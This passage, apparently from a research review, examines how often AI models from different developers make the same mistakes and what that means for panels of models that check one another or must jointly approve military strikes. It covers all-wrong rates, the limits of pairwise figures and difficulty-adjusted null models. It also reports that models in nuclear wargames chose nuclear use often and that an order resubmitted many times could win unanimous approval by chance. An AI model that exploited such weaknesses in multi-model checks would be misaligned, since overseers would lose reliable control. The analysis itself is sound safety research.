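Here k is the number of models and r is their mean pairwise error correlation. The formula comes from survey statistics. The average of k independent measurements has 1/k of the variance of a single measurement, but if the measurements are correlated, the variance falls only to (1 + (k−1)r) ÷ k of that of a single measurement. The effective number is how many independent measurements would give an average with the same variance.

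Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models acting as judges, with a mean correlation of 0.391. The effective number is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The formula works best when all the pairs are about equally correlated. Five copies of one model plus one unrelated model have an effective number of about 1.4, because the copies dominate the average, even though discarding four of the copies would leave two independent models. Kohli checked for this problem with a version of the formula that doesn't assume equal correlations and got nearly the same answer, 2.16.

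A more serious problem is that the effective number describes the reliability of an average, which can be very different from the risk that all the models err at once. In the earlier example, half of each model's errors came from a shared flaw, so the pairwise correlation is about 0.5 and a hundred such models have an effective number of about 2. Two independent models with the same 1% error rate would err together on 1 case in 10,000, but these hundred all err together on at least 1 case in 200, which is at least 50 times as often.

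The **all-wrong rate** measures that risk directly:

all-wrong rate = cases where every model is wrong ÷ all cases

The all-wrong rate also limits how much combining models can help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that if the final answer always comes from one of the models, its accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the all-wrong rate, because there is no right answer to choose when every model is wrong.

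Questions that every model gets wrong are rare, so estimates of their rate are imprecise. In one of Chen's tests, all the models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, a rate of 5.2% with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Even if a test of 130 questions has no such failures, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. The rate also depends on the question format, because a model may guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Adding a model to a group can lower the rate but never raise it, so comparing groups of different sizes can mislead.

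### Why pairs can't settle the matter

The all-wrong rate for three or more models cannot be calculated from measurements of every pair, which would otherwise help when there are so few all-wrong cases. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture joint failure, and Chen gives the general result that groups with the same error rates and pairwise correlations can have different all-wrong rates.

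Three hypothetical trios of models have the same pairwise correlations but different patterns of joint failure. In each trio, every model is wrong half the time and any two are both wrong on exactly a quarter of cases, so every pairwise correlation is 0. In the even trio, either none or two of the models err on each case. In the odd trio, either one or three do. In the independent trio, every combination of right and wrong answers is equally likely.

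| Models that err | Even trio | Independent trio | Odd trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only B | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only C | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| A and B, not C | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| A and C, not B | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| B and C, not A | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The all-wrong rate is 0, 1/8 or 1/4, and no test of two models at a time could tell the trios apart.

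The same thing happens with more realistic error rates. If each of three models errs on 1 case in 100 and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated, each pair errs together on 100 cases per million. All three might err together on none of those cases or on all 100, whereas three fully independent models would all err together on one case per million. Pairwise tests give an upper limit, since three models can't all err more often than any two of them do. But here that limit is 100 times the rate a designer would expect if they took zero correlation to mean full independence.

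The problem usually gets worse as the group grows. Chen compares two explanations for the same pairwise correlation. In the first, cases range smoothly from easy to hard, and each model has some chance of being right even on a very hard case. With enough models, at least one will probably be right, so the all-wrong rate falls towards zero. In the second, a common shock, such as a shared flaw, makes every model fail on a few cases, so the all-wrong rate never falls below the frequency of the shock. The two explanations give the same joint failure rate for two models but increasingly different rates for larger groups.

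Predicting an all-wrong rate from the smooth explanation requires the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs, which is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. Chen confused the two correlations in an earlier version of the analysis, which made the observed all-wrong rate on the mathematics problems look 32 times the predicted rate instead of about 2.5 times.

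### Which figure matters under which rule

The right statistic depends on how the models' verdicts are combined into a decision. If all models must approve before a weapon fires, a wrongful approval happens only when every model approves a case it should have refused, so the figure to measure is the all-wrong rate, the share of such cases that every model gets wrong. Littlewood and colleagues describe the same arrangement in a reactor protection system, where either of two channels can order a shutdown and the system fails only if both channels fail.

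A single model's mistaken refusal is enough to block a legitimate order, so correlated errors make wrongful blocks less common. If three models each wrongly refuse 1 legitimate order in 100, together they block about 3 in 100 when their errors are independent but only 1 in 100 when their errors are identical. Because correlation also makes wrongful approvals more common, a tester should measure errors separately on orders that deserve approval and orders that don't. A single correlation for all orders would mix the harmful effect with the beneficial one.

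Under a majority rule, the decision is wrong only if more than half the models err. For three models, the chance of this is the sum of the three pairs' joint failure rates minus twice the rate at which all three fail, because the sum counts each case that all three get wrong three times. The same three trios give quite different results under each rule.

| Trio | Every model errs (wrongful approval if all must approve) | At least two err (wrong decision by majority) | At least one errs (wrongful block if all must approve) |
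|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Independent | 1/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| Odd | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The even trio is the safest against wrongful approval when all three models must approve, but the worst under majority rule. Three copies of a single model would then do better, because they would be wrong only half the time. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where diversity can make a two-out-of-three system worse.

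Pairwise figures are much more useful when three models decide by majority than when they must be unanimous. All three models can't be wrong together more often than a third of the sum of the pairs' joint failure rates, so the majority's error rate must lie between a third of that sum and the whole of it. For the three uncorrelated models that each err on 1 case in 100, the majority makes between 100 and 300 wrong decisions per million. For the same models, the range for wrongful approval under unanimity starts at zero. With nine models, a majority is wrong only when at least five err at once, and pairwise figures constrain that rate much less.

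Adding models also has different effects under the two rules. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) studies true-or-false questions, using the smooth kind of correlation. It proves that when models are equally accurate and equally correlated, the error rate levels off above zero as models are added, even with the best way of combining their answers. If each model is 90% accurate and the correlation between hidden scores is 0.4, the paper's formula gives a minimum error rate of about 2.1%. If every model had to approve instead, wrongful approvals would keep falling towards zero as models were added, but eventually almost all legitimate orders would be blocked too.

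A majority vote can even become less accurate as voters are added. Eckhardt and Lee consider inputs on which 60% of all possible programs fail. On these inputs, a single program is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three programs is wrong 65% of the time, and larger votes are wrong more often still. Similarly, if most of the models that developers could build would wrongly approve a certain kind of order, a larger panel would be more likely to approve it.

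## How often do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes when answering exam questions, solving mathematics problems or forecasting events. Two models from the same developer usually make only slightly more similar mistakes than two from different developers. But the overlap varies widely between tasks, and very little of the evidence is about decisions to use force.

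### Shared wrong answers on public tests

The largest study is by Kim and colleagues, who used existing model answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered about 12,000 questions, most of them with ten options. Models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% at random. Every pair on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Stanford's agreed more often than they would have at random.

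Kim and colleagues also tested a task closer to a real decision, in which 20 models from five companies rated how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs. They then simulated 20 firms, each using a different model to choose a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate, but the models were clearly rejecting many of the same people.

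Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes on both of the tests they used. They sorted 130 open-weight models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band that came from different developers. This kept several versions of one company's model from inflating the result, though it couldn't rule out distillation between companies. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which would make sense if developers' fine-tuning data has common sources.

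Kim and colleagues found the same trend. On the Stanford leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. They estimate that this rises to about 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Nearly all the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. If the trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

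A model is also a lenient checker of models that make similar mistakes, because it will pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama got 51% right on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen got 41%. Judges also favoured models from other developers that made similar mistakes.

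### Nine models on one panel

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, a panel like one a buyer might put together: GPT-4o and its smaller version, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the answer that 100 people gave most often as correct.

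All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent models would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. They gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time when unanimous. This matters for any method that treats agreement among different developers' models as proof that an answer is correct.

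The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, Qwen3-32B. Kohli estimates that nine independent models with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, because Gemini's mistakes were so similar to those of Claude and GPT-4o that its vote often helped them outvote better answers.

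One weakness of this test is that people disagreed about many of the sentences. When the 100 people were almost evenly split, nine models that agreed on the less popular answer weren't obviously wrong. But Kohli also had the panel choose the better of two replies, a task with clearer right answers. The majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, yet the panel was equivalent to only about 2.0 independent models. On the sentence task, asking the models to reason before answering raised the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

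Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same sentences would be worth about 5.8 independent judges. This assumes that people make the same mistakes only because some sentences are harder to judge than others, so a real group of similar people might be worth fewer. The models are also no longer the latest, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and most of the others in 2025.

### The same two developers on different tasks

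Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of the 36 pairs of models in Kohli's study, with a correlation of 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors. They were the two best models in that study, and the others had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are. A forecast's error is the gap between the forecast and what happened, so a surprising event gives every cautious forecaster an error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated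 errors, even if they had never seen the same information.

The highest figure comes from *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), in which models estimated statistical relationships in small datasets. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash were correlated at 0.96, though based on only 34 estimates. Part of the correlation seems to come from both models confusing a factor's overall link to an outcome with its effect when other factors stay the same.

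| Task | Correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors |
|---|---|
| Set of 62 test tasks | 0.12 |
| Comparing sentences | 0.60 |
| Forecasting events | 0.74 |
| Estimating statistical relationships | 0.96 |

The studies used different versions of the models and measured errors differently, so some of this spread is unrelated to the tasks. Even so, a buyer who measured how often Claude and Gemini fail together on one kind of work would learn little about how often they do so on another.

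### Questions that every model gets wrong

In June 2026, Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers. They included much newer models, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and some small open-weight models. The best model got 54 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. Other models solved 37 of those 54, but no model solved the remaining 17. Any three of these models would therefore all fail at least those 17 problems, and probably more.

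The models all got the same problem wrong about 2.5 times as often as predicted (90% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.4). This happened on only 17 problems, so a few errors in the answer key could change the result, because models that answered those problems correctly would be marked wrong.

| Test | Questions | Every model wrong | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0% to 8.1% |
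| Harder mathematics | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | 2.3% to 7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 0% to about 3% |
| Graduate-level science, written answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2% to 22.0% |

The programming test used only 18 models, and they all failed together about three times as often as the correlations predict. On the science questions, the result depended on the format. When models had four options, at least one model always got the answer right, perhaps sometimes by guessing. When Chen removed the options from some of the same questions, there were about one in eight that no model got right. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a group of models look safer than it would be when writing an intelligence assessment or code.

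### What the developer's name adds

In most studies, models from the same company make only slightly more similar errors than models from different companies, which suggests that a common developer is not the main reason models fail together. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that when both models were wrong, having the same developer raised their agreement by 2.2 percentage points on the Stanford leaderboard and 6.6 points on Hugging Face's. On the CV ratings, it raised the correlation between models' errors by 0.021, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

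Chen compared pairs within a smaller pool of 15 models from nine developers, on a mix of fairly easy tests and then on harder exam questions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports the same comparison for 17 models that answer questions about images, grouped by model family rather than strictly by company. Those 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. The table shows the average error correlations from both studies and from Kohli's sentence task.

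| Task | Same developer or family | Different developers or families |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of easier tests | 0.528 | 0.459 |
| Harder exam questions | 0.402 | 0.380 |
| Comparing sentences | 0.436 | 0.389 |
| Questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |

In every row, pairs from the same developer or family are more alike, but pairs from different developers are still far from independent. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's study were all from different developers: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the panel went from being equivalent to about 2.2 independent models to 1.9. The best models tended to fail on the same items.

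Studies of smaller open-weight models point the same way. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model from Google's Gemma family and a larger Qwen model had errors that were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the effect of model family varied by dataset. It also reports an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same base model that differed only in the random numbers used during training. That is above the average of 0.24 between different models, but well below the 1 that identical errors would give.

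These comparisons probably understate the effect of a shared origin. Some models from different developers may be secretly related, as Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 seem to be. Counting them as unrelated raises the average for different-developer pairs and narrows the gap with same-company pairs. Same-company pairs also often combine a large model with a small one, and a difference in accuracy lowers the correlation between their errors.

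### Trading and software security

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable pairs of models traded shares more alike, while having the same provider made no detectable difference. Seven models acted as share traders in 64 scenarios that varied the share's price, recent trend and analysts' opinions. For each of the 21 pairs, the study measured how similar the models' trading was after removing the part that responded to the gap between a share's price and its real value.

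The result on providers is weak evidence. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of those include only three same-company pairs. An effect would have to be very large to show up in three pairs. Several of the models were also small and cheap, such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. The result on capability is more convincing, mainly because Kim's and Goel's teams found the same pattern in much larger samples.

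A second experiment by Ross and colleagues is more relevant to security, because it involved false information. They simulated markets in which all the traders were copies of the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. In every round, the traders read eight comments falsely claiming that the stated value of the share was 25 to 30% too high. Only 42 to 68% of trades, depending on the model, pushed the price towards the share's real value, compared with all trades when the comments were neutral. With the false comments, prices also strayed five to seven times as far from the real value as they did in a market of random traders.

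The same false comments misled models from both companies. Using several developers' models to judge a proposed strike might therefore give little protection if they all read the same false intelligence report.

In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) ran five small models on their own machines to classify about 65,000 Linux software packages by whether they use encryption. Organisations need this information to replace encryption methods that quantum computers may one day break. The researchers calculated that the five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models.

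That figure isn't comparable with Kohli's, because Hirsch and colleagues calculated it from the models' votes rather than their errors. Five perfect models would always vote the same way and count as one model under this method. The models were also less varied than their names suggest. The DeepSeek R1 in the study was a 5.2-gigabyte file, far too small to hold the full model, so it must have been one of the small versions that DeepSeek built on Qwen or Llama weights.

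In the study, the majority vote was at most two percentage points more accurate than the best single model. The researchers checked 390 packages by hand, deliberately including many on which the models had disagreed. At first, the majority vote was right on 73% of them, while Llama alone was right on 76%. After the researchers improved the instructions for each model, the majority vote reached 85%, the same as the best single model. They also tried four larger online models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, whose majority vote was right on 86% of the packages, compared with 84% for the best of the four alone.

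### Crises and nuclear weapons

We can't estimate how often several models would all wrongly approve a military strike from their error rates on mathematics or exam questions. Those questions have known right answers, whereas experts often disagree about whether a country should use force. In a real conflict, an enemy may also be trying to deceive the models. Crisis simulations are more similar to that situation, but they mostly measure whether models make the same choices, which doesn't establish that those choices are mistakes.

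*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts. In each scenario, the model advised a government by choosing from a fixed set of options. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to every model five times. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most were about a generation behind the latest.

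The models differed most on whether to escalate a crisis. Baidu's ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% of its answers and Zhipu's GLM in 23%. Differences on escalation were statistically significant for 27 of the 28 pairs of models. Almost every answer from every model opposed a country acquiring nuclear weapons, and no pair differed significantly on that subject. Models that were similar on one subject weren't necessarily similar on another. For example, GLM and DeepSeek were the closest pair on escalation but far apart on arms control. Models from the same country weren't necessarily similar either, since the most and least escalatory models were both Chinese.

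Nearly all the models shared some patterns. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. On average, the models chose them in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. All eight chose actual nuclear use, as opposed to a threat, in less than 2% of their escalation answers. Jensen and colleagues point out that differences between countries may reflect real differences in nuclear strategy, so the shared patterns aren't necessarily mistakes.

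Two models with different averages could still approve many of the same orders. ERNIE picked a nuclear option on 8% of occasions and GLM on 23%. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick one on about 2% of occasions (8% × 23%). If ERNIE picked one only when GLM did too, the figure would be 8%. The averages are consistent with either case, but Jensen and colleagues have released all the responses, so anyone could calculate how often the models chose nuclear options on the same prompts.

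*The Prompt War* (2025) gives some reason to expect models from different developers to make overlapping mistakes. It describes how older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decided whether to intervene in a war under varying conditions, such as public support, likely casualties and the chance of victory. Some models were much more willing to intervene than others, but largely the same conditions influenced their decisions. Strong public support at home was a major factor for every model, and international condemnation was the main deterrent for all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models like these would tend to approve intervention in the same cases, though the less willing ones would approve fewer of them.

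A single model's answers can also change between runs. In Jensen and colleagues' study, models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On about a quarter of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If several models had to approve an order, someone who could keep resubmitting it might eventually get approval from all of them by luck, even if the models' errors were unrelated.

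Earlier studies also found both similarities and differences between models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a wargame in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, and a comparison in which seven models' answers to 400 geopolitical scenarios varied substantially.

Longer games can reveal similarities that single questions miss. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Across 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have caused this, though the rules, which were the same for all three models, may also have encouraged it. The models' styles differed in other ways. Claude escalated steadily but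 always stopped short of all-out nuclear war, while Gemini was erratic and was the only one to choose such a war deliberately.

Nuclear use was also far more common than in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Claude escalated to about the same level in both. Comparing Claude and GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would therefore have made them look much less similar than they were under time pressure. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

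## Do models agree more than independent models would?

Models from different developers make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Part of this overlap arises because some questions are hard for every model, though researchers disagree about how large that part is. Much of the excess agreement in earlier studies disappeared when Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty estimated from the models' own answers, but most of it remains when the measure of difficulty comes from people instead.

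### Allowing for difficulty

Nikhil Garg, one of Jo's co-authors, also worked on Kim and colleagues' study of over 350 models, so the objection comes partly from the earlier team. Jo's paper uses the same two leaderboards, with 72 models on Stanford's and 451 on Hugging Face's.

Jo and colleagues use item response theory, a method from exam design that gives every candidate an ability and every question a difficulty. It predicts each result from the two:

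chance that model j gets item i right = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimate all three quantities from the models' answers, then subtract each predicted probability from the actual result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correlation between two models' remainders is their excess agreement.

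When two models both fail a hard question, their shared failure adds almost nothing to the correlation. If each had a 5% chance of getting the question right, both remainders are −0.05, and their product, which feeds into the correlation, is only 0.0025. If each had a 95% chance, the product would be about 0.9.

This method gave slightly higher correlations than the earlier studies when it treated every question as equally difficult. When it allowed difficulty to vary between questions, the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

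The method is especially lenient because it treats each answer option as a separate item. The 14,042 questions on Stanford's leaderboard become 56,168 items, each with its own difficulty. If most models choose the same wrong option, the method rates that option as hard to resist. Much of Kim and colleagues' main evidence, that models choose the same wrong answers, can therefore be attributed to difficulty.

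### Why a rich enough null model always finds independence

Jo and colleagues also prove that for any group of models, however alike, some null model makes their answers look independent. For example, two copies of one model fail on exactly the same 1% of questions. Suppose the null model has two types of question, one on which each copy is certain to fail and one on which each is certain to succeed. Once you know a question's type, you know both results, so the first copy's result tells you nothing new about the second's, and the copies look independent.

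The same trick works for any number of models if the null model allows a separate type of question for every possible pattern of right and wrong answers. That takes at most four types for two models, eight for three and 1,024 for ten.

More ordinary null models have a milder version of the same effect. As Jo and colleagues went from allowing for one kind of ability to allowing for several, the remaining correlations moved towards zero on both leaderboards. A claim that models are independent "after allowing for difficulty" therefore means little unless the researcher defines difficulty.

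Jo and colleagues advise researchers to choose a null model based on theory, before looking at the results, and then to check whether other reasonable null models give the same answer. Someone choosing AI models to check one another would want to know about agreement that comes from shared training, so their null model shouldn't count that agreement as expected.

### How similar models hide their similarity

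Their second finding weakens the first. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost unrelated, even though they probably share much of their design and training data. Correlations between them appeared only as the researchers added other companies' models.

Suppose five copies of one model take an exam. They all get each question right or all get it wrong, so the program estimates that every question is either very easy or very hard. It then predicts every result almost perfectly, which leaves almost no prediction error to correlate between models. If five unrelated models also take the exam and get half of the "very hard" questions right, the program rates those questions as only moderately hard. It no longer predicts that all five copies will fail them, so their joint failures appear as excess agreement.

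Jo and colleagues got the same result with 57 simple models they trained to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Forty were random forests, which looked uncorrelated when analysed alone. Their similarity appeared when the analysis also included the 17 models of two other types and 25 artificial ones that gave right answers at random.

Frontier models could have the same problem as the five copies. If they all learned the same misconception from the web, no other model of similar ability can expose it, and the analysis will count it as difficulty. A low excess correlation could therefore mean that the models are independent or that they are all alike. Jo and colleagues couldn't tell which was true of Stanford's leaderboard. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, they concluded that some of the similarity was real. The models there formed two clusters that matched their makers and families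 better than the subjects they were good at.

An audit of MMLU, the exam behind the Stanford data, also suggests that a question's difficulty depends on the model's family. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted a similar formula to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models. Between 30% and 45% of the questions, depending on the family, were noticeably easier or harder for Mixtral, Solar or Yi models than for equally able Llama models. A formula that gives each question a single difficulty can't capture these differences.

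### Difficulty measured by people

One solution is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli could do this because 100 people had judged every pair of sentences in the nine-judge study. Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, then simulated nine independent judges with the real judges' error rates in each group.

Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's 22-point shortfall against independent judges, or about 1.5 points. With ten groups instead of three, it explained 13.5%. Across the study's three datasets of this kind, 66 to 87% of the shortfall remained unexplained.

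Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally. This preserves the effect of difficulty but breaks every other link between the judges. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles produced one as high as 0.391. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones.

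Some of the joint failures seem to reflect a shared tendency to answer "contradiction" too often. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the mistakes came from answering "contradiction" when most people didn't. Contradiction was the right answer for only 16.5% of items.

The two ways of measuring difficulty differ most on questions that are easy for people and hard for models. Suppose 95 of 100 people understand a sentence correctly and all nine models misread it. If we measure difficulty by the models' answers, this is a very hard question, so it is unsurprising that they all failed. But the question is easy if we measure difficulty by people's answers, and nine identical failures then suggest a shared flaw.

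Kohli's method probably underestimates the role of difficulty, though. Three or even ten groups make a coarse scale. Disagreement between people also measures how ambiguous an item is, which isn't quite the same as how hard it is. And some tasks are hard for language models for reasons unrelated to what their developers share. Counting the letters in a word, for example, was long hard for models because they read text in fragments rather than letters. Jo and colleagues' method has the opposite bias, since it counts any failure common to all the models as difficulty. Running both methods on the same set of answers would show how much their results differ.

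### Faulty answer keys and other flaws in tests

Some apparent shared errors come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, all the models that know the right answer give that same answer and are marked wrong.

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) looked at 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with over 12,000 questions. All 37 missed the same 160 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option that the answer key marked wrong. This near-perfect agreement mostly reflected bad questions, since in six of the seven cases the key was wrong or more than one option was right.

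Bradley considers such cases exceptional and thinks most of the keys are right, but reports no check of the other 153 questions. Agreement on the 160 varied widely. On a typical question, about 60% of the models chose the most popular wrong answer, compared with 23% expected from random picking. These were 2024 models. Newer ones would presumably solve many of the 160, so faulty questions would make up a larger share of those that every model misses.

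Faulty answer keys are common enough to matter. Gema and colleagues' earlier re-check of MMLU covered 5,984 of the questions in Paquin and Jain's audit and flagged 374 (6.25%). Judged by the models' answers, the flagged questions were nearly a standard deviation harder than the rest. A null model that estimates difficulty from those answers will therefore treat many questions with faulty keys as hard, and Jo and colleagues' correction correctly removes the agreement on those questions.

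Faulty keys could also partly explain why stronger models tend to make more similar mistakes. Suppose that 6% of a test's keys are wrong and that two models' real errors are independent and never match a faulty key. If each model really gets 30% of questions wrong, the faulty keys alone produce a measured error correlation of about 0.12. The correlation rises to about 0.53 if each model really gets only 5% wrong, and to 1 if neither makes any real errors, because most or all of the answers marked wrong are then correct.

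In at least one study, removing the suspect questions made little difference. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

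Different models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After the researchers removed that trend, the correlation between two models' errors was still 0.60 to 0.69. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that the cause is unclear, since either similar training text or properties of the questions could explain the correlation. The largest model had 72 billion weights and none used extended reasoning, so frontier models might do better.

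The same study also shows that averaging a model's answers to a question can help little even when those answers are independent of one another. Each model answered every question hundreds of times, and its answers to any one question varied independently around its usual answer. But the usual answer was often far off, so averaging 30 answers typically removed only 1.7% of the error. If the answers had also been unbiased, averaging would have removed 74 to 79%.

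Another flaw in multiple-choice tests is that models favour some positions in the list of options. Two models that both avoid option D will agree more often than chance would predict, whatever the question. Ding (2026) allowed for this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, which compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. The expected figures in the table come from shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves its preference for certain letters.

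| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The first two results are unlikely to be chance, but the result for Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. All three comparisons also use the same GPT-4.1 answers, so they aren't separate confirmations. The expected figures don't allow for one wrong option being more tempting than the others, which was Jo's objection to the larger studies. On six of the 46 questions, all four models were wrong, and on one of these they all chose D when the answer key had B. Ding suspects that a few of the answers in the key are wrong.

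### Answers with no key

Many tasks a government might give a model, such as drafting an assessment or proposing options in a crisis, have no answer key. This makes it hard to say how much agreement is too much, and Jo and colleagues don't know what a suitable null model for free text would look like.

Jiang and colleagues measured agreement by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists. A score of 1 means the answers have identical meanings. Answers from two different models to the same open-ended request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2, which Jiang and colleagues now describe as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

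*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* uses responses that Jiang's team collected to make a stricter comparison. It measures the similarity of pairs of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8, which the original study treated as a sign of convergence. Much of the apparent similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

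Some similarity remains unexplained. In the original study, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end of that range is almost the same as the score for pairs with different ideas. These results are better evidence that each model repeats itself than that rival models share ideas.

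Jiang and colleagues also pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and counted how many models had contributed to the 50 most similar answers. The average was about eight. It would be one if each model's answers were completely distinct from the other models' answers, and about 22 if the models' answers were indistinguishable. Nobody has worked out what the count would be for 25 human writers.

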